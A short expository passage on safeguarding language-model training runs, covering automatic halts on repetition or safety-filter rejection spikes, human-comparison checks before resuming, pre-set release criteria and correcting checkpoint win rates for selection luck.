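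Some alarms should stop a run before anyone investigates. Stopping automatically has little downside when repetition suddenly jumps or a safety filter starts rejecting a much larger share of outputs. A rule based on the filter's rejection rate could have halted the GPT-2 run that a sign error ruined overnight. For less obvious failures, the team can pause training and resume it if human comparisons show no decline. It also helps to decide beforehand which results will block a release, since OpenAI overrode its testers' vague unease about GPT-4o when the other results looked good.

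If the comparisons confirm a decline, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint, most naturally the one with the highest measured win rate. Part of that checkpoint's lead will be luck. With 1,530 comparisons each, the best-looking of ten equally good checkpoints will appear about two percentage points better than it really is. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts gives a fairer estimate of its win rate.
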